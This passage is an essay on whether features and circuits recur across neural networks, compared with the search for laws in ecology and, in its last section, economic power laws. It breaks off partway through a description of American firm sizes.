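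Olah and colleagues' main example was the curve detector. In an early layer of InceptionV1, an image network, they found a family of units that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one unit gradually stopped responding and the next in the family took over. The weights showed that each unit added up the responses of simpler curve detectors arranged along the curve. They then set weights by hand to do the same thing, and the result behaved much like the original. A less obvious family of units responds to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

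They found both families in four image networks of different designs, and a few such simple features even in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and didn't know whether such features were typical.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of visual features and use it for every new network. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues compared the second case to biology in a world where every species had completely different parts in its cells. One could still study a particular species, but a general science of cells would have little point. They also allowed for an intermediate case, in which only some lessons carry over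 from one model to the next.

### Matching single units

An earlier test had produced mixed results. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks of the same design on the same photographs, starting from different random parameters. Each network classified just under 59% of the test photographs correctly. Li and colleagues matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another whose responses correlated most closely with its own. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations close to 1, but the worst had only about 0.3. On average, units matched best in the first layer, worst in the fourth, and somewhat better again in the fifth.

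Some of the poor matches may have arisen because the networks divided the same information among their units differently. One network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five. Similarly, two surveyors could both locate every point in a field, one using distances north and east and the other using distances north-east and north-west, without having a direction in common. Li and colleagues found signs that groups of units covered the same subspace, which corresponds to the field in this comparison, even where the individual units differed.

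Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar test on units in language models, which they call neurons. They chose conditions that should favour recurrence, using five models with the same design and training data but different random starts. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens and found its best match in each of the other models. To allow for chance matches, they also calculated the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted it:

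excess = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

A neuron with a typical best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 has an excess of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, although they acknowledged that no threshold is obviously right. In GPT2-medium, about 1.3% of neurons (1,253 of 98,304) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT2-small.

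Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. Many responded to a single word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to a comma just before the current word, to position in the text, or to a topic such as medicine. Near the output, many neurons raised or lowered the probability of a related group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Neurons that raise probabilities became more common after about the middle of the network, but at the very end, neurons that lower them were more common. This pattern held in all five GPT2-medium models and in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, so it recurred much more widely than individual neurons did.

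The universal neurons may also matter out of proportion to their number. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) finds that they appear early in training and mostly stay universal, especially in later layers. Setting their outputs to zero clearly changed the models' predictions, while doing the same to all the other neurons changed the predictions very little.

Still, a share of 1–5% is low for networks that differ only in their random starts, possibly because neurons are the wrong parts to compare. Olah and colleagues had found a single neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If networks pack several features into each neuron, two networks could have the same features but pack them differently, and hardly any of their neurons would match.

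### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers try to unpack these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the internal numbers of the first. It approximates each representation h as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary:

h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + z_F e_F

Here e₁ to e_F are the directions, F is the size of the dictionary, and z₁ to z_F are their strengths for this input, nearly all of which are zero. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping few directions active. Some versions limit the active directions by adding a penalty to the loss. Others, called TopK, keep only the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero. Each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers guess its meaning from the texts that activate it.

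Many researchers hoped that these directions were the features the network really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder learned 32,768 candidate features. Paulo and Belrose matched the features in pairs to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Only 42% were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. In a layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared 30%.

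Some of the features that appeared only once had clear and accurate explanations, so being easy to interpret doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder usefully divides up a network's activity but doesn't give a complete list of its true features. The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per input, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with a penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did. Earlier work with smaller dictionaries had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2.

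In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones. Removing stable features also damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

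The individual directions of the unstable features changed between runs on the same network, but together they covered nearly the same subspace every time, so they were not just noise.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain why common features should be the stable ones. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very long list. They prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder whose dictionary is too small for the whole list will learn the most common atoms, and that a larger dictionary will add rarer ones. Learning separate atoms works better than learning combinations of them. For example, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day is still better off with a separate word for each. A single word for both would save space when they appear together, but describing a tree on its own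 would then take two words, one for the pair and one for the missing pavement.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two large models that turn texts into representations. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had matches in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions in which the data vary most, usually produced no overlap and never more than 15%. Some broad features split into narrower ones as the dictionary grew and, as the theory predicted, returned when it grew further.

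These results make Paulo and Belrose's figures less discouraging, because much of the disagreement seems to involve rare features. But Peng and colleagues varied the autoencoder's size and training text, and did not test whether separately trained language models have the same atoms.

### What the measuring tool contributes

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on one network, so the network's own features were the same in both cases, but the measured overlap was 42%. This method would presumably also find an overlap of about 42% between two different language models with exactly the same features. We can therefore learn little from a low overlap between models until we know how well two autoencoders agree on a single model. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), for example, reports that only 5% of features transfer between language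 models of different architectures. This may reflect a real difference, but we can't tell how large it is without the same figure for two autoencoders trained on one model.

The tool can also make models look more alike than they are. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single autoencoder for four language models, with adapters that first translate each model's representations into a common space. When two models were given the same text, about 24 of the 32 most active features in one were also among the 32 most active in the other. The overlap was just as high for a fifth model that the autoencoder had not seen in training. That is far above chance for a dictionary of 32,768 features, and shows that the models contain much of the same information. But the adapters are meant to make the models comparable, and all the models use one dictionary, so the overlap doesn't show that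 each model had those features before the translation.

A rotation is a much more restricted kind of translation, because it keeps every distance and angle the same. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that features in copies of a small language model match after a rotation but point in different directions without one, and therefore proposes that networks share features only up to a rotation. If a single rotation lines up thousands of directions, the agreement is real, but nobody could find a feature in a new network just by looking in the same direction as in the old one.

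Even a feature that recurs and is easy to interpret may not be something the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which autoencoders trained on language models with random parameters also produced features with plausible explanations. To interpret an overlap between models, researchers therefore need to compare it with results from a second autoencoder on the same model and from an untrained model.

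### Small networks that learn arithmetic

In very small networks, researchers can often work out the algorithm from the weights, without an autoencoder. A popular task is modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and others found that one small network learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

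Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this idea to other operations, such as shuffling five objects, where the network must find the single shuffle that has the same effect as two in a row. There are several ways to assign each shuffle a table of numbers, or matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. Chughtai and colleagues studied networks of two designs on seven families of operations, with four random starts each, and concluded that all of them learned to multiply such matrices.

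Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks on shuffles of five objects. The networks differed in which sets of matrices they learned and in how many. The team called this weak universality, meaning that networks share a general method but not the particular features and circuits that carry it out. Stander and others later cast doubt on even the shared method. They analyzed the same kind of network and found a different algorithm, based on sorting the shuffles into blocks. Two careful teams described the same kind of network differently, so we have to treat the researcher's interpretation as part of the measuring tool too.

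Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found more than one algorithm for modular addition itself. They trained networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping back to 0 after 58. Some networks used the angle-adding method, which the researchers called the Clock. Others used the Pizza, which also places the numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint of the two being added.

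On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15°. So does the point halfway between 12 and 1, and the same goes for every other pair that adds up to 1. The line therefore gives the answer. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because the halfway point is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The formulas for how strongly the network favours a candidate answer c show the difference:

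Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. Different values of w place the numbers around the circle in different orders. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer 33% of the time, and three circles together gave it 91% of the time.

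The algorithm a network learned depended on its design in a fairly orderly way. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, the mechanism that determines how much a language model draws on each earlier token. Networks with weak attention used the Pizza algorithm and those with strong attention used the Clock, with a sharp switch in between. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher attention strength. This pattern is a better candidate for a law than just saying that networks share an algorithm, because an experimenter can set both the attention strength and the width. However, only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers.

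McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) offer a possible way to reconcile these results. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the algorithms of simpler networks are all versions of one general procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number in that range leaves both remainders. Similarly, each unit in the network responds to a group of possible answers, and the right answer is the one that best fits all the active units. McCracken and colleagues think the block-sorting algorithm for shuffles fits the same pattern.

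This description predicts that the number of different values of w a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of possible answers. That prediction could have been wrong, so the description isn't so vague that it would fit any two algorithms. Their formula guarantees a 90% chance that the right answer wins by a tenth of its own score if a network has five randomly chosen values for 59 possible answers, or nine for 5,900. The number of values that trained networks learned did grow roughly logarithmically, for both algorithms and for networks without attention, except in the simplest networks, which learn every possible value. The theory predicts the general form of the solution but not the circuit, because it doesn't predict which values a particular network will learn.

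### Circuits in language models

Even a single language model may not use the same circuit each time it does the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes tests on 32 variants of four tasks, which differ, for example, in whether a sentence is active or passive. Circuits found on one variant often failed to account for the model's behaviour on another.

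How much circuits recur depends heavily on the level of detail at which they are described. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how much of a circuit recurs across examples of a task in the model Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of whole components, such as a complete attention unit, scored between 91% and 100%. Circuits made of autoencoder features scored 22% and 29% on two tasks and at most 5% on three others. In a task where the model must name the person who receives something, the features that recurred represented the sentence template, while those that picked out the right name changed from one example to the next. The high scores for whole components are not very surprising, since a large component does many things and the model is likely to need it for most examples. Before testing whether circuits recur across models, researchers should check that they recur within each model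 at the same level of detail.

### The same output from different insides

Arithmetic networks show that one task can have several solutions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example with two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a position in the picture and outputs the colour there, so the picture shows everything the network can do. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked and letting the computer vary them. Kumar and colleagues trained the second by ordinary gradient descent to copy the first's output.

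The two networks have little in common internally. The Picbreeder network represents the symmetry of the skull in its early layers and uses the same parts for both halves. Changing one of its weights can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network draws the two halves with separate, tangled parts, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. They also examined directions other than the individual units, in case looking only at units had hidden an orderly structure, but the disorder remained.

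Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that the model uses separate mechanisms to add different things. The evidence is weak, because a single mechanism could also make such errors, and Kumar and colleagues accept that these errors become harder to find as models grow. The skull is also an unusual task, because the trained network saw every position in the picture and so never needed to use the symmetry to predict something new. Their comparison is between breeding and gradient descent, whereas the universality claim is mainly about networks trained by gradient descent.

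When the data have independent parts, networks seem to represent them separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one experiment, tracking all combinations of the parts would have taken 242 dimensions, while tracking each part separately took only 10. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) takes up Kumar and colleagues' concern by adding a term to the loss that encourages regular internal patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks. The skull example shows that networks can behave identically without having similar features. If features recur, the data or the training method must contribute, as well as the task.

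### Which features recur

Features close to the input, such as curve detectors in image networks and neurons for single words in language models, recur most reliably. Some features near the output also recur, including neurons that raise or lower the probability of particular words. Image networks matched each other least well in their middle layers. Detailed circuits recur much less than general methods or the overall arrangement of a network, and which of several equally good solutions a network learns often depends on its random starting weights.

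Whether a feature recurs seems to depend more on how often it is active than on how simple it is. Many of the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found were very simple, such as fragments of words or punctuation marks, but they were active less often than the stable ones, which included broad concepts that can appear in many different words. The relation isn't exact, since Paulo and Belrose found some frequently active features that didn't recur.

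A relation between how common a feature is in the training data and how often it recurs across models would be more useful to a theory than a list of universal features, because researchers could test it by changing the data. For example, they could train several language models on text in which legal citations were ten times rarer than usual, and check whether fewer of the models learned a feature for them. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts which features an autoencoder will find in a given model, but not yet which features the model itself will learn.

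## Ecology: regular patterns with few general laws

Ecologists knew of smooth power laws long before anyone trained a large neural network. Some of these patterns are about a century old, so ecologists have had time to learn how far the patterns hold and whether establishing them leads to a theory.

### The species-area relation

The number of species S on an island rises with its area A roughly as

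S = c·A^z

Ecologists fit the constants c and z to the data, and for islands z is often around 0.25. An island with ten times the area then has 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times as many species. If an island of 10 square kilometres has 50 species of bird, one of 100 square kilometres should have about 89. Doubling the number of species takes 16 times the area. Ecologists can also use the formula for a rough estimate of how many species remain after a habitat shrinks. If people clear 90% of a forest, about 0.1^0.25, or 56%, of its species should eventually remain.

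In *Are There General Laws in Ecology?*, Lawton (1999) reports that when the number of species is plotted against area on logarithmic axes, the points usually, but not always, lie on a straight line, and that the pattern differs between local, regional and continental scales. So an ecologist can't measure the line's slope, z, on one group of islands and rely on it for a national park elsewhere.

The species-area relation has several plausible explanations. Larger islands tend to have more kinds of habitat. They also hold larger populations, which are less likely to die out by chance, and they receive more of the seeds and animals that arrive from elsewhere. Each of these could produce a similar curve. Lawton suggests that the most robust patterns in ecology may be the ones with several possible explanations, since different processes can then produce them in different places. If that is right,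 we can learn little about the cause of the species-area relation from how widely it holds.

### Kleiber's law

In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber compared 13 kinds of mammal, with masses from 150 grams to 679 kilograms. He concluded that their metabolic rate B, the energy a resting animal uses per second, rises with body mass M as

B = B₀·M^(3/4)

where B₀ is a constant. An animal 16 times as heavy as another should therefore use only 8 times as much energy, or half as much per gram. Other quantities seem to follow related power laws. Heart rate falls roughly as M^(−1/4) and lifespan rises roughly as M^(1/4), so the heavier animal's heart should beat half as fast for twice as long.

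Biologists had previously expected an exponent of 2/3, because a resting animal loses heat mostly through its surface, and an animal that is twice as long in every direction has four times the surface and eight times the mass. The exponents 2/3 and 3/4 are hard to tell apart over a small range of masses. For a tenfold difference in mass, 2/3 gives 4.6 times the energy and 3/4 gives 5.6 times. For a 10,000-fold difference, they give 464 times and 1,000 times.

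Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed an explanation for 3/4 in 1997. They treated the blood supply as a network in which every vessel splits into n smaller ones, again and again, until the blood reaches C capillaries. Capillaries are assumed to be the same size in every mammal, so an animal's metabolic rate is proportional to C. The rest follows from the shape of the network:

- Each vessel supplies a volume of the body roughly proportional to the cube of its length. Its n branches together supply the same volume, so each branch is n^(−1/3) times as long as the vessel it came from.
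- Pulses from the heart would partly bounce back at each fork if the total cross-section of the vessels changed there. To avoid this waste of energy, each branch has 1/n of the cross-section of the vessel it came from.

Going back from a capillary to the aorta, the cross-section grows by a factor of n at every fork, or by C in all. The length grows by n^(1/3) at every fork, or by C^(1/3) in all. The aorta's volume is therefore C^(4/3) times that of a capillary. Each level of the network holds n^(1/3) times as much blood as the next level down, so in a large network the total is close to a fixed multiple of the volume of the aorta. Blood volume is also proportional to body mass, which gives

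M ∝ C^(4/3), so B ∝ C ∝ M^(3/4)

Eight times as many capillaries need 16 times as much blood, because the vessels that reach them have to be longer and wider. West and Brown (2005), in *The origin of allometric scaling laws in biology from genomes to ecosystems*, called the approach a quantitative, predictive theory and applied it to plants and growth as well as blood vessels. For a while, the theory seemed to explain Kleiber's law.

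### The dispute over the exponent and the derivation

Later work challenged both the exponent and the derivation. In 2001 Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, found that the 1997 conclusions did not follow from the stated assumptions. West and his co-authors had said that the branching pattern came from minimising the energy lost in pumping blood. For pulsing blood, their equations implied vessel walls of negative thickness, and a reasonable correction gave an exponent of 6/7. Assuming the branching pattern from the start still gives 3/4, but the pattern then needs another explanation.

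Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008) were more sympathetic to the approach in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, but found that the model gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal. In small vessels, friction matters more than reflected pulses, and the most efficient network increases in total cross-section at each fork. Small vessels make up a larger share of the network in small animals. Over the range of sizes found in mammals, the model gives an average exponent of 0.81, and the exponent should fall towards 3/4 as animals get larger.

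The data bend in the opposite direction. *Curvature in metabolic scaling* (Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues, 2010) analysed measurements from 637 mammal species. For the 447 species with known body temperatures, the slope on logarithmic axes rose from 0.57 for the smallest to 0.87 for the largest. The curve explained only slightly more of the variation than a straight line (96.1% against 95.8%, before allowing for temperature), so the curvature is easy to overlook. But it explains much of the long-running disagreement over the exponent, because the slope of a straight line fitted to curved data depends on which animals are in the sample.

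Dodds and colleagues had already seen signs of this. In one large collection, the exponent was 0.668 for the 357 mammals under 10 kilograms and 0.710 for all 391. Even Kleiber's data gave about 0.67 for the five lightest mammals and 0.75 for the other eight. Dodds and colleagues also found that 32 of the 67 entries in an influential 1945 table were not raw measurements. Most of those 32 came from formulas that researchers had fitted earlier, so they could hardly count as new evidence for a power law.

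Theorists can change the model to fit the data. Kolokotrones and colleagues obtained the right kind of curve by moving the point in the network where one type of branching changes to the other. They had no independent reason to put it there, though, and said that a more detailed calculation would have to show whether the change was realistic. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026) derives the exponent again for networks with different branching, on the grounds that the resources needed to build vessel walls also affect a network's shape. It does at least state that the result doesn't apply to rivers, whose branches come from erosion and movements of the Earth's crust.

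Outside mammals, the exponent varies much more. Glazier (2022), in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, counted 358 studies that found significant variation in the exponent and 22 that supported a single value of 3/4. Most exponents lay between 0.5 and 1. They changed with temperature, activity and way of life, and even differed between populations of small crustaceans in springs with and without predatory fish. A count of studies is a crude measure, because many cover a single species with a narrow range of sizes. But Glazier also cites a survey of 642 relationships, in which 50% of the exponents differed significantly from 3/4. Among the relationships with the widest ranges of mass, 89% did.

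Defenders of the law often reply that it holds best across very different species. Glazier answers that from bacteria to large mammals, average body mass varies by a factor of about 10¹⁴, but average metabolic rate per gram varies by a factor of less than 100. Under a single 3/4 power law, metabolic rate per gram would fall by a factor of about 3,000 over that range.

The average exponent is still often near 3/4. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Intraspecific Versus Interspecific Scaling of Metabolic Rate*, studied 174 cold-blooded species and found an exponent of 0.768 across species and an average of 0.760 within them. The average within species was 0.816 for fish but 0.722 for earthworms and their relatives. Wang and Zhao warn against treating the overall figure as a universal constant, since it probably comes from averaging over groups that scale differently. Kleiber's law still gives a good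 first estimate of an unmeasured mammal's metabolic rate, but its exponent is not fixed at 3/4, so a theory does not have to reproduce that value for every group.

### Lawton's contingency thesis

Lawton accepted that ecology has many laws if a law is just a widely observable tendency, which is closer to what we have called a regularity. He also accepted that living things obey universal laws, such as those of thermodynamics, and he counted natural selection among them. But nobody could use these universal laws to predict the existence of kangaroos. Most ecological rules are contingent, meaning that what happens depends on the circumstances.

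Lawton thought that the amount of contingency depends on the scale, and that it is manageable for one species or a few. There may be ten million species of plants and animals, but their populations behave in only a few basic ways, such as settling at a steady level, rising and falling in cycles, or fluctuating chaotically. One model of the grey partridge, a British game bird, correctly predicted different population levels under different kinds of farming and predator control. The same general form of the model also seemed to work in continental Europe and North America, once its numbers were replaced with local measurements.

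Communities, in which many species interact in one place, are much harder. Lawton's main example was his own twenty-year study of the insects that fed on a patch of bracken, a large fern, at Skipwith Common in Yorkshire. The patch held between 15 and 19 species each year, with an average of just over 17. Common species tended to stay common and rare ones rare, although their order of abundance drifted slowly. The need to avoid ants limited how and when the insects fed, while competition between species had no detectable effect.

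These are real regularities, and Lawton understood a good deal about what produced them at Skipwith. But he had no way to tell which processes would matter in an unstudied community. Predators might control one community and competition another, and a species that strongly influenced one might have little effect in the next. Lawton discusses an attempt by the ecologist Thomas Schoener to classify communities by six properties of their organisms, such as body size, and six of their environment, such as how harsh it is. Even if each property had only two values, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, kinds of community. More than a decade after Schoener proposed the scheme, nobody had seriously tested it.

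Whole lakes look like a counterexample because ecologists can predictably change the amount of algae by adding or removing the top predatory fish, even though a lake contains hundreds of species. Lawton replied that the result depends on a short food chain with only a few important species, so the problem is really about populations. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because an ecologist can reclassify any predictable community as a population problem.

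Simple patterns return at very large scales, where the details partly average out. To explain why the bracken had about 17 species instead of 2 or 170, Lawton looked at the number of bracken-feeding species in the surrounding region. If competition limited how many species could live together, the local number should level off as the regional number rises; otherwise, the two should rise in proportion. In a review of published cases, Lawton counted at least 23 that fitted a straight line, including bracken insects, and 15 that curved, some only slightly.

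This is much simpler than following every insect, but it doesn't let us predict whether the next case will be straight or curved. Modest levels of disturbance can also produce a straight line even when competition is strong. The same difficulty affects one of the best-known patterns in ecology, the increase in the number of species towards the equator. Ecologists have long known about this pattern, but Lawton found no consensus on its cause.

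Lawton concluded that ecologists should spend less time on this "middle ground" and more on patterns at large scales. Contingency made the results from the bracken patch hard to transfer, but the patch was fairly predictable from one year to the next.

### Testing how resilient the generalizations are

Some ecologists thought the problem was the questions being asked. Oikos' *'Synthesizing ecology'* (2011), a post by a community ecologist for the journal that had published Lawton's essay, argues that population ecology looks simple because its questions are very general. Ecologists often ask whether populations grow more slowly when they are crowded. If they asked instead how much of the slowdown came from each predator, disease and food shortage, they would find endless special cases in population ecology too. An equally general question about communities is whether species tend to recover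 when they become rare. This is a good argument for comparing the two fields on equally general questions, although someone managing a particular forest may need the detailed answer.

Linquist read the thesis as a claim about unstable causal relations and objected that Lawton had supported it with the wrong kind of evidence. In 2015, Linquist considered the thesis untested.

A year later, *Yes! There are resilient generalizations (or "laws") in ecology* (Linquist et al., 2016) reported a test based on 240 meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many earlier studies. *Generality in community ecology* (Cottenie, 2013) describes an early version of the project, in which the team sorted existing meta-analyses by the level of ecology they covered and recorded whether each had found evidence of a general effect.

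Linquist and colleagues measured resilience, which is close to what Woodward calls invariance, along three dimensions. A generalization is taxonomically resilient if it holds for different groups of organisms, such as birds and insects. It is resilient across habitats if it holds in different environments, such as forests and grasslands, and across scales if it holds for both small plots and large regions. They found that generalizations about communities were as common and as resilient as those about single populations or whole ecosystems.

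The survey reports, for example, that breaking up a habitat reduces pollination, removing herbivores increases plant mass, and invasive species increase stored nitrogen. These generalizations are useful to conservationists, and they count against the claim that every community is a special case. As stated, though, they give only the direction of an effect. To know how much pollination a particular meadow will lose, an ecologist still has to study that meadow or very similar ones.

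The choice of dimensions is also open to question. Lean (2019), in *General Unificatory Theories in Community Ecology*, gives the example of the claim that warmth makes a certain predator more successful. Testing it on other predators changes the subject of the claim but not its background conditions. In the terms used earlier, a generalization that covers more species has wider scope, which is not quite the same as greater invariance. Because the survey used published meta-analyses, it covered questions that many ecologists had already found worth studying, so it could not show how many other relations in communities are unstable.

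The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Linquist and colleagues showed that many effects recur in communities under varied conditions. Lawton had mainly denied that anyone could predict which effects would dominate in a new community, and a list of recurring effects doesn't provide that prediction.

### Laws without a unifying theory

Lean accepts that ecology has laws but argues that it lacks a theory to connect them. He compares Kleiber's law to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were reliable long before Newton's theory of gravity explained them. Kleiber's law is less reliable than Kepler's laws, given how much its exponent varies. But the comparison still illustrates that collecting more regularities, or more cases of each, doesn't by itself explain why they hold.

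A theory would also help scientists combine laws. Galileo's law gives all falling bodies the same acceleration, but a snowflake falls much more slowly than a hailstone. Physicists can calculate the difference because gravity and air resistance both affect acceleration. Ecologists often have no common quantity like this. One of their laws may concern the mass of plants, another the number of prey species, and a third the effects of "invasive species", a term that different studies define differently. Ecologists may then have no agreed way to combine the effects of two laws that apply to the same meadow.

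Ecology once had a candidate for a general theory, called niche theory. Ecologists described each species by the resources it uses, and tried to explain which species live together by how much their needs overlap. The theory connected competition, food webs and evolution, but by the 1990s it had lost its central place in ecology, partly because it often failed to match real communities.

Lean's preferred successor comes from the ecologist Mark Vellend, who borrowed its structure from population genetics. In his scheme, only four processes change which species live in a community and how common they are: selection among species, random drift, dispersal, and the formation of new species. Competition, predation and drought would all count as selection, because each favours some species over others. On Skipwith Common, one could ask how much the mix of insects depended on selection by ants and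 how much on which species happened to arrive.

The scheme gives ecologists a common vocabulary, and Lean thinks it is promising but has serious problems. It is general, but it doesn't specify how strong each process will be in a particular community, so ecologists can't use it alone to calculate an exponent or predict which species will be common. Gunton and Gilbert, in *Laws in ecology*, are more hopeful that the search for empirical laws can make ecology more unified and predictive, and they cite large-scale spatial patterns as one area where this search has succeeded.

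Colyvan, Damuth and Ginzburg (2019) point out in *The Dawn of Universal Ecology* that without laws to find, ecologists would seem to be supplying only a collection of local models. Lean's argument suggests that ecologists could have many laws and still be left with only a collection.

### Convergent evolution

Biology's counterpart to universality is convergent evolution, which gave sharks and dolphins their similar shapes. Among plants, cacti in the Americas and some spurges in Africa both have thick, water-storing stems and spines, although they belong to different families. Similar climates also tend to produce similar vegetation. The ecologist Robert Whittaker plotted the main types, such as desert, savanna and tropical forest, against average temperature and rainfall, and each type occupied its own part of the diagram. Lawton considered this one of ecology's best generalizations, but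 noted that Australia's eucalypts are an exception.

Anoles, which are small tree-living lizards, evolved into several distinct types on the four largest Caribbean islands, including long-legged lizards that live low on tree trunks and short-legged ones that creep along twigs. Genetic comparisons show that most lizards of the same type on different islands evolved separately. But only Cuba and Hispaniola have all six of the main types, and most anoles on the American mainland don't fit the same classification. So even among closely related animals, the pattern is strong only within a limited range of conditions.

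Usually only the general solution repeats. Humans and octopuses both have eyes with a single lens that focuses light onto a light-sensitive layer. In human eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of this layer and leave a blind spot where they pass through it, while in octopus eyes they run behind it. Similarly, kangaroos graze on open land much as deer and antelope do elsewhere, but they hop. Someone who knew the climate and food supply might have predicted that Australia would have a large grazing animal, but probably not that it would hop.

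Biologists disagree about how much such cases show. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that if the history of life were run again, the result would be very different, because small accidents have large effects later. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, replied that convergence is so common that many outcomes, including intelligence, were likely to appear eventually.

Experiments with bacteria partly support both. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them under identical conditions. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells. After about 31,000 generations, one population also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks from the start. When Lenski's team restarted this population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from samples taken after about 20,000 generations,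 so earlier mutations seem to have made it more likely. But in 2016 another team, using conditions that favoured citrate feeders much more strongly, saw the same ability evolve within about 100 generations, so how rare an outcome appears can depend heavily on the conditions.

Part of the disagreement is about how to describe traits. Birds, bats and insects all evolved wings, but the convergence is much less impressive if one compares the bones, skin and feathers. Separate lineages may also not be fully independent. Humans and octopuses inherited related genes that help to start the growth of an eye, so their eyes evolved from some of the same starting material. Above all, biologists tend to notice the cases where evolution converged. A fair estimate of how often evolution repeats itself would have to include all the cases where similar organisms met similar conditions and did not converge,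 which are much harder to recognise and count.

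## Economics: power laws and relations that break under new policy

Economists, like ecologists, have often had to defend the claim that their subject has laws. A physicist once asked the economist Paul Samuelson for an economic law that was both true and nontrivial. Samuelson named comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. Gabaix (2016), in *Power Laws in Economics*, points out that this law is qualitative, whereas physicists usually want numbers. He answers that economics has a series of power laws, which he considers well established by data and understood theoretically.

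Some of these laws relate two quantities, as the species-area relation does. The pay of chief executives rises roughly as the cube root of firm size, so the head of a firm eight times as large earns about twice as much. Most of the others are distributions, which describe how common each size is. The chance that a share price moves by more than x in a day falls roughly as 1/x³ for large movements. A movement of ten standard deviations (a measure of the typical movement) is therefore about 125 times rarer than one of two. If movements followed a bell curve, it would be about 10²² times rarer.

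### The sizes of American firms

The best-known case is the distribution of firm sizes. Axtell (2001), in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, used Census data on about five million American firms in 1997, measuring size by the number of employees. The probability that a firm's size S is larger than s was roughly
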